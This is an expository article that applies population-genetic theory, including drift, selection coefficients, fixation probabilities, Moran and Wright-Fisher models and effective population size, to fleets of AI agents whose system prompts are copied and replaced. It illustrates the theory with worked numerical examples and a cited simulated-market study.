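# Selection and Drift in Competing Populations of AI Agents

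## Selection, drift and what counts as a population of agents

Population genetics studies how the shares of different hereditary types in a population change over time. Two causes of change are natural selection, in which some types leave more copies because of their traits, and drift, in which some types leave more copies by chance. Biologists developed the theory for plants and animals, but little of it depends on genes. People now copy, modify and discard AI agents, agents pick up habits from one another, and developers build new models out of old ones. The theory applies to all of these processes wherever its conditions hold.

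A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Its weights, a large file of numbers, store what it learned in training. An agent is a language model set up to do a job. It has standing instructions (the system prompt, which precedes every task), some tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, and usually a loop that feeds the result of each action back to the model until the job is done. Two agents running on the same model can behave quite differently because their system prompts differ. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used very simple agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. All twenty ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a single tool for submitting the answer to an arithmetic problem, and differed only in their system prompts.

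### Ten agents and two prompts

Suppose a firm runs ten agents, five with system prompt A and five with an equally good prompt B. Every so often the firm shuts down one agent at random and replaces it with a copy of one of the other nine, also chosen at random. The first agent shut down carries B with probability 1/2. If it does, five of the nine remaining agents carry A, so the chance that A rises from five agents to six is 1/2 × 5/9, or about 28%. The chance that A falls to four is the same. In the remaining 44% of cases, the new agent has the same prompt as the one it replaces, so the split stays at five and five.

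So A's count goes up and down at random, with no tendency in either direction, until one prompt is lost. When there are nine A agents and one B, there is a one-in-ten chance that the B agent is the next to be replaced, which would leave no B to copy. The same holds for A when only one A agent is left. One prompt is therefore certain to take over all ten agents eventually, after about 58 replacements on average, although neither is better than the other. If the firm started again from the same ten agents, either prompt would be equally likely to win.

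This example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A and B are *variants*, the competing heritable types. An agent and all its descendants by copying form a *lineage*, so the example starts with ten lineages but only two variants. Random change in the variants' shares is *drift*, and *fixation* occurs when every agent carries the same variant. A variant's *fitness* is the expected rate at which it leaves copies, relative to its competitors. A and B have equal fitness, so the difference between them is *neutral*. A *generation* is the time the population takes to replace itself once. Here that is ten replacements, so the average takeover takes about six generations.

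Now suppose A is slightly better, so that whenever the firm chooses an agent to copy, each A agent is 10% more likely to be chosen than each B agent. This proportional advantage is A's *selection coefficient*, s, which here is 0.1. At five against five, A's chance of gaining a place rises to 28.9% and its chance of losing one falls to 26.6%. This advantage is small compared with the random changes, so A ends up with all ten places in only about 60% of runs, and B, the worse prompt, takes them all in the other 40%. The next section gives the formula for these figures.

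### The conditions for selection

*The Units of Selection*, by the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), gives the usual conditions for selection: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin deliberately left the mechanism of inheritance open and counted cultural inheritance as sufficient. Selection does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. Similarly, the shares of different agent lineages can shift even while every lineage is growing.

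Lewontin's third principle, that fitness must be heritable, is slightly too strong, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). Only the trait has to be heritable. If tall parents have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if tallness brings no advantage from then on. Godfrey-Smith summarizes selection as change due to inherited variation that causes different rates of reproduction.

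Heredity here requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation. Copying need not be exact, which matters for agents because a language model often does the copying. Pilgrim and colleagues, for example, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation" each time. When copying is this loose, a lineage can reach fixation even though no particular wording is likely to.

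The word "causes" in Godfrey-Smith's summary matters because a trait can spread without causing agents to be copied more often. Suppose every prompt that tells the agent to check its arithmetic also opens with a polite greeting. If the checking makes the firm copy those agents more often, the greeting will spread too, even though selection acted only on the checking. Someone who reads only the winning prompt can't tell which sentence made the firm copy those agents more often.

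The three conditions also do not guarantee change. Godfrey-Smith discusses an imaginary population in which the rich have more children and wealth runs in families, but children tend to end up a little poorer than their parents. With suitable numbers, the two effects cancel and the distribution of wealth does not change. *Mutation bias* is a tendency of the copying process to push variants in one direction, regardless of their fitness. An example would be a model that makes prompts a bit longer at every rewrite.

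Like selection, drift requires variation and heredity, but it does not require differences in copying. Without variation there are no shares to change, and without heredity a lucky gain would not carry over to the next generation. Drift also requires a finite population, because in an infinitely large one the lucky gains and unlucky losses would average out.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran this case as a *neutral control*, a condition that keeps copying and variation but makes survival and parentage random. Each round they removed two of the twenty agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen parents. After 25 rounds, or about two and a half generations, an average of 6.7 of the twenty founding lineages remained. The largest had grown from 5% of the population to 32%. The design ruled out any advantage, but someone who saw only the family tree might well have credited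 that lineage's growth to a good prompt.

### Three things to copy

Applying the theory to a real population requires knowing the length of a generation and N, the number of individuals that can be copied or replaced. Both depend on what is passed on.

Population size and generation length are easy to define for agents and their prompts. N is the number of agents running at once, and a generation is N replacements, or ten rounds in the control just described. Copying can also happen without any shutdowns. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users each choose a model and a general attitude for their AI assistant. A user then compares payoffs with a random peer and copies the peer's choice with a probability that depends on the difference. At the study's setting, the standard form of this rule has users copy a peer who earned one unit more 73% of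 the time, a peer who earned the same 50% of the time, and a peer who earned one unit less 27% of the time. Better choices therefore tend to spread, although worse ones can spread too. Here N is the number of users, and each switch counts as one death and one birth.

Agents can also pass on conventions without being replaced. In a *naming game*, agents meet repeatedly in pairs, and each tries to pick the same name for an object as the other. The variant is the name, and N is the number of agents that can hold one. An agent loses a name when it switches to another, so a generation is roughly the time in which each agent has had one chance to switch. These definitions are less clear if agents can remember several names at once. Fitness also differs here because a name works better the more agents already use it, which biologists call *frequency-dependent selection*.

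Model weights are the hardest case. Developers seldom train a model from scratch. They usually take the weights of an existing *base model* and train them further on a smaller set of data, which produces a *fine-tune*, and others may then fine-tune that. Publishing a fine-tune does not delete its parent, so strictly speaking no model ever has to die. The most sensible population size, N, is probably the number of models that developers would still consider building on, and a model leaves the population when they no longer would. A generation is one step from parent to fine-tune, which can take an afternoon or a year.

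With such uneven timing, counting offspring is not enough to measure fitness. Godfrey-Smith compares two types of organism that both reproduce by splitting in two, one after a day and the other after two days. Every individual has exactly two offspring, but after four days a single founder of the fast type has sixteen descendants and a founder of the slow type has four. For populations like this, a "generation" is an idealisation, and fitness has to mean copies per unit of time. Using a headcount for N also usually understates the strength of drift, so population geneticists use an *effective population size* instead.

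### Is drift a process or a result?

Philosophers of biology disagree about what "drift" refers to. One view treats it as a kind of process, and the standard illustration is an urn of coloured balls, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* traces back to the 1930s. Drawing balls blindfolded, without regard to colour, is drift, while looking for red balls is selection, even if the person picks black ones by mistake. Millstein, the main defender of this view, holds that the process must be distinguished from its outcome, so an unlikely result of selection is still selection. The view also implies that drift occurs even in an infinite population, where it has no visible effect.

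On the rival view, drift is defined by results. In *The Difference Between Selection and Drift*, Brandon (2005) defines it as any deviation from the expected result due to sampling error. He gives the example of an urn with fifty red and fifty black balls, from which someone draws four, putting each one back. In one version, every ball has the same chance of being drawn. In the others, sticky paint on the red balls raises the chance of drawing red to 55% or to 75%.

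| Result of four draws | Equal chances | Red at 55% | Red at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 red | 6.3% | 9.2% | 31.6% |
| 3 red, 1 black | 25.0% | 29.9% | 42.2% |
| 2 red, 2 black | 37.5% | 36.8% | 21.1% |
| 1 red, 3 black | 25.0% | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| 4 black | 6.3% | 4.1% | 0.4% |

Going from equal chances to slightly unequal ones barely alters the odds, yet on the process view equal chances mean pure drift and slightly unequal ones mean selection. Brandon thinks this puts the line in the wrong place, since exact equality must be rare in nature and nearly every real population would count as under selection. The only sharp break Brandon finds is at the extreme where every ball has a chance of either 0 or 1 and no deviation can occur.

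Defenders of the process view reply that both processes can run in the same population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis*, which the biologist Maxime Lamotte studied in over 900 populations. Camouflage gave some shell colours an advantage, but the few snails that founded each new colony were a chance sample of colours. Godfrey-Smith raises a different problem with deviation from expectation, which is that a result can match the expectation by accident. If A was expected to gain one place and gained it because of a power cut, the result would match the expectation even though fitness did not cause it.

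In what follows, drift means change in variants' shares caused by chance in which agents leave copies and which disappear, with no tendency in either direction. As in Brandon's usage, it can happen alongside selection, as it does in the ten-agent example with s = 0.1. As in Millstein's, a change counts as drift because of its cause, whether or not the result is surprising. "Neutral" refers to the special case in which there are no fitness differences. The choice of definition doesn't affect the predictions, since a given N and s imply the same spread of possible outcomes under either one.

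Both camps also face the practical difficulty that a single outcome gives very little evidence about its cause. Two red and two black balls are about as likely from the fair urn as from the slightly sticky one. With the ten agents, some prompt is certain to take over whether or not fitness differs, so a takeover is not evidence of a fitness difference. A's win is only weak evidence that A was fitter, because A had a 50% chance of winning if the prompts were equal and about a 60% chance if it had its 10% advantage.

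Even a long record of changing frequencies may not show whether drift or selection caused the changes. Millstein draws a single zigzag that could come from drift or from selection in a changing environment. Biologists faced a related problem in the 1940s with the scarlet tiger moth. Ronald Fisher and E. B. Ford argued that its gene frequencies varied too much from year to year for drift to be the cause. Sewall Wright answered that they had no population counts for the years with the significant changes. If numbers had crashed in those years, drift could have caused the changes. Lamotte had better evidence from comparing many snail colonies. The small colonies differed from one another more than the large ones did, as expected under drift.

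## The mathematics of chance and advantage in a fixed population

Drift is stronger in small populations, such as Lamotte's smaller snail colonies, because luck averages out less in them. To calculate how much stronger, population geneticists use models that fix the number of individuals at N and specify exactly who copies whom. The two standard models, Wright-Fisher and Moran, both assume that any agent can replace any other and that each variant's fitness stays the same, however common it or its rivals become.

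### Two ways to replace a population

In the Wright-Fisher model, the whole population turns over at once. Suppose a firm has N agents, of which i carry variant A and the rest carry B. A's fitness relative to B's is r = 1 + s. At the end of each month the firm shuts down all N agents and starts N new ones. For each new agent it draws a parent from last month's list, and the same parent can come up several times or never. Each A agent has r tickets in this lottery and each B agent has one, so every new agent carries A with probability

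p = ir / (ir + N − i).

Next month's count of A agents is the number of successes in N independent trials, each with probability p. With 100 agents, half of them A, and s = 0.01, the expected count is 50.25 and the standard deviation is 5. In one generation, selection adds an average of a quarter of an agent to A's count, while chance typically changes the count by several agents in either direction. Selection can still prevail over many generations because it always favors A.

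The model takes its name from Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright. Both derived formulas from it in the 1920s and early 1930s, though neither wrote it down explicitly, according to Ewens's *Mathematical Population Genetics* (2006). In 1958 the statistician P. A. P. Moran changed it so that births and deaths happen one at a time. At each step the firm removes one agent at random and copies one, using the same lottery tickets as before, and N steps make a generation. The ten-agent firm described earlier follows Moran's model, except that it never copies the agent it has just shut down. This makes little difference to the odds. With s = 0.1 and five agents on each side, A wins 62% of the time in Moran's model and 60% under the firm's rule.

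In both models, if there is no fitness difference, a variant's chance of fixation equals its starting share. Ewens gives an informal argument for this. Eventually every agent in the population will descend from a single agent in the starting population. Without fitness differences, each starting agent is equally likely to be that ancestor. A variant with 30% of the agents therefore has a 30% chance of taking over, and a single newcomer has a chance of 1/N.

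### The chance that one newcomer takes over

The Moran model also has an exact solution when fitness differs. When i of the N agents are A, A's count rises by one if the firm removes a B and copies an A, which has probability (N − i)/N × p. It falls by one if the firm removes an A and copies a B, which has probability i/N × (1 − p). The chance of a fall divided by the chance of a rise is 1/r, however common A is.

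Let φ(i) be the probability that A eventually takes over, starting from i agents. After the next replacement A has gained one place, lost one or stayed where it was, and φ(i) must equal the average of φ over those three cases. Rearranging gives

φ(i+1) − φ(i) = (1/r) × [φ(i) − φ(i−1)].

In other words, each additional A agent adds 1/r times as much to A's chances as the one before it. The first adds φ(1), because with no A agents the chance is zero. The next adds φ(1)/r, the one after that φ(1)/r², and so on. With all N places A has already won, so the N contributions must add up to 1:

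φ(1) × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = 1.

The bracket is a geometric series, which sums to (1 − 1/r^N)/(1 − 1/r). The fixation probability of a single newcomer is therefore

φ(1) = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

If r = 1, this formula gives 0/0, but the series is then a sum of N ones, so φ(1) = 1/N as before. Adding the first i contributions gives the probability for any starting count i, φ(i) = (1 − 1/r^i)/(1 − 1/r^N). With i = 5, N = 10 and r = 1.1, this gives the 62% above.

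### Kimura's formula and the factors of two

The Wright-Fisher model has no solution this simple because A's count can jump from any number to any other in one generation. Kimura (1962), in *On the probability of fixation of mutant genes in a population*, avoided this problem by treating A's share, x, as changing continuously. Physicists treat a diffusing particle the same way, which is why the method is called the "diffusion approximation". It works well when N is large and s is small.

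The approximation needs only two facts about a generation, the average change in A's share (M) and the variance of that change (V). The fixation probability φ(x) then satisfies

M φ′ + (V/2) φ″ = 0.

In the Wright-Fisher model, M = s x(1 − x) and V = x(1 − x)/N. The term x(1 − x) cancels, so the slope of φ falls at a constant proportional rate, 2Ns, as A's share grows. This is the continuous version of the constant factor 1/r in the Moran derivation. The solution that runs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 is

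φ(x) = (1 − e^(−2Nsx)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

For the Moran model, Ns replaces 2Ns in both exponents. Kimura's original formula has 4Ns rather than 2Ns because he was writing about plants and animals that carry two copies of every gene, so N individuals hold 2N copies. An agent has one system prompt, so the single-copy version applies.

Another reason the Moran and Wright-Fisher formulas differ is that the number of copies an agent leaves varies more by chance in the Moran model. A Wright-Fisher agent lives for exactly one generation, and its number of copies follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. A Moran agent stays until the firm happens to remove it, and the longer it stays, the more chances it has to be copied. Its number of copies follows a geometric distribution with the same mean but a variance of 2, as *Taming the diffusion approximation through a controlling-factor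 WKB method* (2020) points out. About half of all Moran agents leave no copies, compared with 37% of Wright-Fisher agents. So per generation, drift is twice as strong in the Moran model, while selection is equally strong in both.

Many real replacement schedules fall between the Wright-Fisher and Moran models. Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, let a fraction ρ of the population turn over at each step and found that Kimura's formula still holds, with 2Ns/(2 − ρ) in place of 2Ns. Setting ρ = 1 recovers Wright-Fisher, and a very small ρ recovers Moran. Pilgrim and colleagues replaced two of their twenty agents per round, so ρ was 0.1 and the exponent would be 1.05Ns, close to the Moran value. The factor of two between the models is worth getting right, although people who run agents will seldom know s to within a factor of two.

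### What a 1% advantage is worth

The table gives exact Moran probabilities for a variant A that is 1% fitter than B (s = 0.01).

| N | N × s | Newcomer, no fitness difference | One A among B agents | One B among A agents | A wins from half the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.096 | 51% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0157 | 0.0059 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.0099 | 0.0000005 | 99% |

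With ten agents and a 1% advantage, someone who knew which variant was better could forecast the winner from an even start barely more accurately than by tossing a coin. With 1,000 agents, the same knowledge makes the forecast almost certain. A's advantage is the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from population size. The balance between drift and selection depends on the product Ns. When Ns is well below 1, drift decides the outcome, and a variant's starting share is the best available forecast. When Ns is well above 1, selection decides between variants that are both already common.

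The threshold exists because selection has limited time to act. It can change the shares only while both variants are present, and drift alone removes one of them within about N generations. An advantage of s per generation can therefore accumulate to about Ns at most. For small Ns, Kimura's formula gives a precise version of this result, in which A's expected gain in share over the whole contest is N times its expected gain in the first generation (half that in the Moran model). Kimura credits the result to the geneticist Alan Robertson, who was studying how far breeders could improve a herd before they ran out of variation. With ten agents split five and five, A's expected gain in the first generation is 0.25 percentage points. The total in the Moran model is half of ten times that, or 1.25 points, which accounts for the 51% in the table.

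Selection has a somewhat stronger effect in the Wright-Fisher model. From an even start, A wins 52%, 73% and more than 99.9% of the time in the three populations. When A starts as a single newcomer, it wins about 10.9%, 2.3% and 2.0% of the time.

### Why most improvements disappear

In the column for a single A newcomer, the chance of winning falls from 10.5% to 1% as the population grows from 10 to 1,000, even though selection comes to dominate. The newcomer goes from being 1.05 times as likely to win as a neutral newcomer to almost ten times as likely, but 99 out of 100 such improvements still die out in the population of 1,000. An even larger population does not help, because the probability levels off at 1 − 1/r, which is very nearly s.

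Fisher discovered in 1922 that a new variant, however good, can easily be lost, because it starts as one individual that may leave no copies. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (Charlesworth, 2022) retraces the argument. While a variant is rare, its carriers hardly ever compete with one another, so each can be treated as founding an independent family line. If a variant has a 10% advantage and the number of copies it leaves follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1.1, its chance of being lost after one generation is e^(−1.1), or 33%.

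J. B. S. Haldane worked out the ultimate probability in 1927. Let π be the chance that a newcomer's line survives for good. The line dies out only if the lines of all its copies die out. For Poisson numbers of copies with mean m = 1 + s, this gives

1 − π = e^(−mπ).

For m = 1.1 the solution is π = 0.18, so a newcomer with a 10% advantage still disappears 82% of the time. For small s, expanding the exponential to second order gives π ≈ 2s. More generally, π is approximately 2s divided by the variance in the number of copies, which gives 2s for Wright-Fisher and s for Moran. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, proved that this rule holds for a broad class of copying schemes in large populations when s is small but larger than about 1/√N.

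A is most likely to die out while it has few copies. In a large Moran population, its chance of winning from i copies is about 1 − 1/r^i. With s = 0.01, A has an even chance at 70 copies and a 95% chance at about 300. As a rule of thumb, a variant is fairly safe once it has a few times 1/s copies, and this number doesn't depend on N. In a firm with 100,000 agents, a prompt with a 1% advantage will almost certainly vanish if the firm gives it to one agent, but will almost certainly win if the firm starts it on 300 agents, or 0.3% of the total. Introducing it to one agent on each of 300 separate occasions would work equally well.

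When Ns is high, it is safe to predict that a fitter variant will beat a less fit one if both are common, but not which of many possible improvements will spread, since each has to survive its first few generations by luck. Charlesworth notes that this is why separate populations facing the same selection pressure may adapt through different mutations, and gives human resistance to malaria as an example.

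These results assume that A's advantage is the same in every generation. Kimura also considered an advantage that varies at random, as it might if one prompt were better for some months' tasks and worse for others'. In his example, the average advantage is a tenth of its variance, as it would be if A were 1% fitter on average, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points across generations. Starting from a 1% share, A then has only about a 3% chance of winning, even in a population so large that ordinary drift matters only for variants with a handful of copies. With a steady 1% advantage, A would be almost certain to win. Increasing N does not remove the randomness in A's advantage, because a bad month affects every A agent at the same time.

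### How long a takeover takes

A fixation probability describes the eventual outcome, which may take many generations to arrive. Kimura and Tomoko Ohta showed in 1969 that in a population of effective size N, where each individual has two gene copies, a neutral newcomer that takes over needs 4N generations on average. With one copy each, the average is 2N generations in the Wright-Fisher model and about N in the Moran model. *The length of time required for a selectively neutral mutant* (Kimura, 1970) put the standard deviation of the takeover time at 54% of the mean, with a long tail of slow takeovers.

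By Ewens's formulas, a neutral newcomer that dies out in a Wright-Fisher population of 1,000 does so after about 14 generations on average, while the one in a thousand that takes over the whole population needs about 2,000. If the firm replaced its agents once a week, 2,000 generations would last about 38 years. If two equally good variants each started with half the population, one would replace the other after about 1,400 generations on average.

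A fitter variant's rise takes time proportional to (ln N)/s once it has got past its risky start. The logarithm means that a larger population slows it down only slightly. For s = 0.01, the diffusion approximation gives these average times for a Wright-Fisher newcomer that succeeds:

| N | Neutral newcomer | Newcomer with a 1% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 generations | 190 generations |
| 1,000 | 2,000 generations | 700 generations |
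| 100,000 | 200,000 generations | 1,640 generations |

In a population of 100 agents, then, the speed of a takeover is almost no help in judging whether the winner was better. It is a very clear indication when there are 100,000 agents, because drift is very unlikely to spread a variant from one copy to the whole population in a couple of thousand generations.

In the neutral control that Pilgrim and colleagues ran, a single founder's descendants should make up the whole population after an average of about 20 generations, or 200 rounds, according to the formula of Alexandre and colleagues. The control stopped after 25 rounds, so its result reflects only an early stage of drift.

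### Neutral and nearly neutral evolution

In 1968 Kimura used this mathematics to argue for the *neutral theory* of molecular evolution, according to which most molecular differences between species are neutral changes fixed by drift. If each new copy has a probability μ of carrying a new neutral variant, a population of N produces Nμ such variants per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of fixation. The population therefore fixes neutral variants at a rate of Nμ × 1/N = μ per generation, whatever its size. If harmless rewordings arise at the same rate per copy, a firm with ten agents and a firm with ten thousand will accumulate them equally fast in the long run.

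Neutral takeovers can outnumber advantageous ones even where selection is effective. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 99 out of every 100 newcomers are neutral and the remaining one has a 1% advantage. The favoured newcomer is about ten times as likely to take over as any single neutral one, but neutral newcomers are 99 times as common, so about ten out of every eleven takeovers will be neutral. To judge whether a winner was better, an observer needs to know how common improvements are among newcomers, as well as N and s.

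The neutral theory also predicts that species with short generations should evolve faster per year, because neutral changes accumulate at a constant rate per generation. But proteins turned out to evolve at roughly the same rate per year in species with long and short generations. Ohta proposed the *nearly neutral theory* in 1973 to explain this. It holds that most changes to proteins are slightly harmful, with an s so small that whether selection can remove them depends on population size. Large animals tend to have long generations and small populations. More of the slightly harmful changes spread through small populations, which makes up for the slower turnover. DNA that does not code for proteins is closer to strictly neutral, and its rate of evolution does depend on generation time, as the theory predicts.

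The table of Moran probabilities shows that slightly harmful variants are much more likely to take over small populations than large ones. In a population of 1,000 A agents, a newcomer carrying variant B, which has a disadvantage of about 1%, has about one chance in two million of taking over. In a population of ten, it has a 9.6% chance, compared with 10% for a neutral newcomer. Such variants therefore become fixed at 96% of the neutral rate in the small population and at 0.05% of it in the large one.

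*Formal properties of the probability of fixation* (McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin, 2013) discusses a simple identity for the Moran model. In a population of N agents, a lone A among B agents is r^(N−1) times as likely to take over as a lone B among A agents, where r is the fitness of A relative to B. If A has a 1% advantage, this ratio is 1.09 with ten agents, 2.7 with a hundred and about 21,000 with a thousand.

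The identity also predicts how much time the population spends on each variant in the long run. Suppose copying occasionally turns A, the better variant, into B and equally often turns B into A, but so rarely that each new variant has taken over or died out before the next appears. The population then alternates between all A and all B. It is all A 52% of the time with ten agents, 73% with a hundred and over 99.99% with a thousand. If copying turns A into B ten times as often as the reverse, these figures become 10%, 21% and 99.95%. A population of a hundred would then spend most of its time as all B, even though selection favours A in every generation.

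The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch named the resulting limit the *drift barrier*. Selection can keep improving a trait as long as the next improvement gives an advantage of more than roughly 1/N. Below that, drift undoes improvements about as readily as selection establishes them, and the trait stops improving. For twenty agents the barrier is around 5%. A firm with twenty agents that relied only on copying the more successful ones could not expect to keep a prompt improvement that gave a 1% advantage, though it could find and keep the improvement by testing the prompts directly.

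Lynch used the barrier to explain why genomes differ so much between species. Larger populations should have lower mutation rates, less superfluous DNA and more finely tuned adaptations. One exception is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which makes more errors than baker's yeast when it transcribes its genes, although its populations are larger. One explanation is that a large population can also evolve ways of making errors harmless. An individual that makes fewer errors then gains almost nothing, and this small advantage may fall below the barrier even when N is very large.

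## Effective population size: why counting agents is not enough

The fixation formulas use N, the number of agents, to measure the strength of drift. This is right only if agents carrying the same variant all have the same chance of leaving copies every month. Suppose a firm runs 10,000 agents, and once a month it picks ten at random, makes a thousand copies of each and shuts down the original 10,000. The next month's mix of prompts depends entirely on which ten the firm picked, so the variants' shares will fluctuate about as much as they would in a firm with ten agents.

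Population geneticists handle such cases with the *effective population size*, Ne, the size of a Wright-Fisher population that would drift as much as the real one. Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1931. According to *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*, he first worked out the rate of drift in an ideal population, then pointed out that real parents leave very unequal numbers of offspring, which can make the effective number far smaller than the actual one.

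### Unequal numbers of copies

The usual formula comes from asking how often two agents have the same parent. Suppose the population stays at N, and let k be the number of copies that an agent leaves in the next generation. Those k copies form k(k − 1) ordered pairs of siblings, out of N(N − 1) ordered pairs in the whole new generation. Writing E for an average over agents and adding up the contributions of all N parents, the chance that two random members of the new generation are siblings is

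N × E[k(k − 1)] / (N(N − 1)) = E[k(k − 1)] / (N − 1).

Because the population size is constant, k averages 1, and E[k(k − 1)] is then equal to V, the variance of k. The chance is therefore V/(N − 1). In a Wright-Fisher population of size Ne, each new agent draws its parent independently, so two of them have the same parent with probability 1/Ne. Setting the two probabilities equal gives

Ne = (N − 1)/V.

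This derivation does not depend on genes. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) uses the same formula for habits that people learn from one another, with k as the number of people who learn from a given role model. In the Wright-Fisher model V is 1 − 1/N, so Ne equals N. In the Moran model V is about 2, so Ne is about N/2.

In the firm that picks ten agents a month, one agent in a thousand leaves 1,000 copies and the rest leave none, so V is about 1,000 and Ne is about 10. Suppose prompt A has a 2% advantage (s = 0.02). Drift decides the outcome because Ne × s is only 0.2, even though N × s is 200. From an even start, A wins about 55% of the time, whereas using N instead of Ne would make its win look nearly certain. Takeovers are also much faster. If the two prompts were equally good, one would replace the other after about 14 generations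 on average, compared with 14,000 in a Wright-Fisher population of 10,000.

For a newcomer, both numbers matter, because its starting share is 1/N while the strength of drift depends on Ne. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* gives the fixation probability as

(1 − e^(−2sNe/N)) / (1 − e^(−2sNe)).

With 1,000 individuals and a 10% advantage, this comes to 33% if Ne is 2,000, 18% if it is 1,000 and 4% if it is 200. When Ne × s is large and s is small, the formula reduces to 2s/V, the version of Haldane's rule that Boenkost and colleagues proved. In the 10,000-agent firm, a single newcomer with a 2% advantage has a 0.012% chance of taking over, barely more than the 0.01% chance of a neutral one. If Ne were 10,000, the newcomer with the advantage would have a 3.9% chance.

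Ne exceeds N when the number of copies per agent varies less than it would under random copying. If a firm replaces each agent with exactly one copy of that agent, V is zero and there is no drift. Deffner and colleagues cite a survey of wild species in which Ne/N ranged from 0.19 in a pine to 3.69 in a mosquito.

Counting only the agents that leave copies is not enough either. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* compares several ways in which ten parents could produce 75 offspring. If five of the parents have fifteen offspring each, Ne is 5.3. If eight have offspring but two of them produce 69 of the 75, Ne is 2.0.

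V should include only differences unrelated to the competing variants. If the firm copied ten agents because their prompts were better, that would be selection and would show up in s. But a firm can have a sensible reason for its choice and still cause drift. For example, it might promote an agent for satisfying its customers when the agent merely had easy customers that month. The promotion was then luck unrelated to the prompt, because the agent's copies inherit its prompt but not its customers.

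### Changes in population size

When the population size changes, the small generations affect drift most. In a generation of N agents, the chance that two of them are siblings is 1/N, and the average of these chances over many generations sets the rate of drift. Ne is therefore the harmonic mean of the sizes, which is one divided by the average of 1/N. Deffner and colleagues give the example of a population of 1,000 that fell to ten individuals ten generations ago and then recovered. Its average size over the ten generations is about 900, but its Ne is about 92. If one act of copying in ten produced something new, they would expect 41 different variants in this population and 223 in a population that had stayed at 500.

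A *bottleneck* does lasting damage because regrowth restores the number of agents but not the lost variants. If 50 agents in 1,000 carry a certain prompt and only ten randomly chosen agents survive, the prompt has a 60% chance of disappearing. A firm would create a bottleneck if it rebuilt its fleet from a few saved agents after an outage, or expanded a ten-agent pilot.

Steady growth, by contrast, helps newcomers survive. If a fleet grows by 10% per generation, a newcomer with no advantage leaves 1.1 copies on average. Its line has an 18% chance of surviving for as long as the growth lasts, the same chance as a newcomer with a 10% advantage has in a large fleet of constant size. But its share of the fleet does not rise on average. The survival of a lineage in a fast-growing population is therefore poor evidence that it has an advantage.

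Growth also separates two meanings of Ne that are equivalent when population size is constant. Suppose one A agent and one B agent are the parents of 10,000 new agents, each copied from a randomly chosen parent. Any two new agents have a 50% chance of having the same parent, so Ne is 2 if it measures shared ancestry. But A's share will be within a percentage point or so of 50%, so Ne is 10,000 if it measures changes in share. The second figure is the one that matters for predicting which variant will win. *Protein evolution depends on multiple distinct population size parameters* argues more generally that a real population may need several such numbers, depending on what one wants to predict.

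### When one agent supplies much of the next generation

Kimura's approximation assumes that no individual's offspring make up a sizable part of the next generation. *The equilibrium allele frequency distribution for a population with reproductive skew* (Der and Plotkin, 2013) studies populations that break this assumption. In the paper's simplest model, the population stays the same until a random moment, when the offspring of one randomly chosen individual replace a fixed fraction of it.

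Suppose the fraction is 30% and A has a 20% share. With a 20% chance, the parent is an A and A's share rises to 44%. Otherwise it falls to 14%. The average is still 20%, so A is at no disadvantage, but an observer would see its share fall four times out of five.

Okada and Hallatschek (2021), in *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions*, found the same pattern in a model with "jackpots" of all sizes. Each individual's expected contribution to the next generation follows a power law, with the chance of exceeding u falling as 1/u^α. When α is between 1 and 2, V has no fixed value, because larger populations have more extreme luckiest members. They simulated neutral variants that started with a 1% share. The average share stayed at 1%, but the median fell towards zero. The more common variant has more chances to hit a jackpot, so it gains in most runs,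 while a few huge jumps by the rare variant keep the average at 1%. Someone who saw only a few such populations could easily conclude that the common variant was fitter.

Jackpots also make a newcomer with a real advantage less likely to take over. Birkner, Boenkost and colleagues (2023), in *On the fixation probability of an advantageous allele*, proved that in a closely related model, a newcomer with advantage s takes over a large population with probability approximately (αs)^(1/(α−1)). Setting α = 2 gives the familiar 2s. With α = 1.5 and a 1% advantage, the chance is about 1 in 4,400, roughly ninety times lower than with α = 2, if the population is much larger than 10,000. Okada and Hallatschek had already reached the same result up to a constant. They explain that a newcomer needs a jackpot to take over, and that getting one depends more on luck than on fitness.

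A single value of Ne does not fully describe the effects of drift. Der and Plotkin showed that populations with the same Ne, as measured by changes in share, can maintain different amounts of neutral variation. Among such populations, those that follow the Wright-Fisher model maintain the least.

A headcount can be very misleading in an epidemic, because a few infected people often cause most of the new infections. *Lineage frequency time series reveal elevated levels of genetic drift* (Yu, Ascensao and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 490,000 coronavirus genomes collected in England between March 2020 and December 2021. The study split each major variant into lineages assumed to be equally fit and tracked their shares from week to week. Drift and data collection errors both make these shares fluctuate, but only drift accumulates over time, so the study could separate the two.

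The virus drifted as if the number of infected people were 20 to 1,060 times smaller than it was. Published estimates of superspreading were too low to explain the gap. Yu and colleagues suggest that part of it may come from community structure, with infections circulating inside groups. *Uncovering heterogeneous intercommunity disease transmission from neutral allele frequency time series*, a later analysis by region, found a smaller gap, with factors between 18 and 29.

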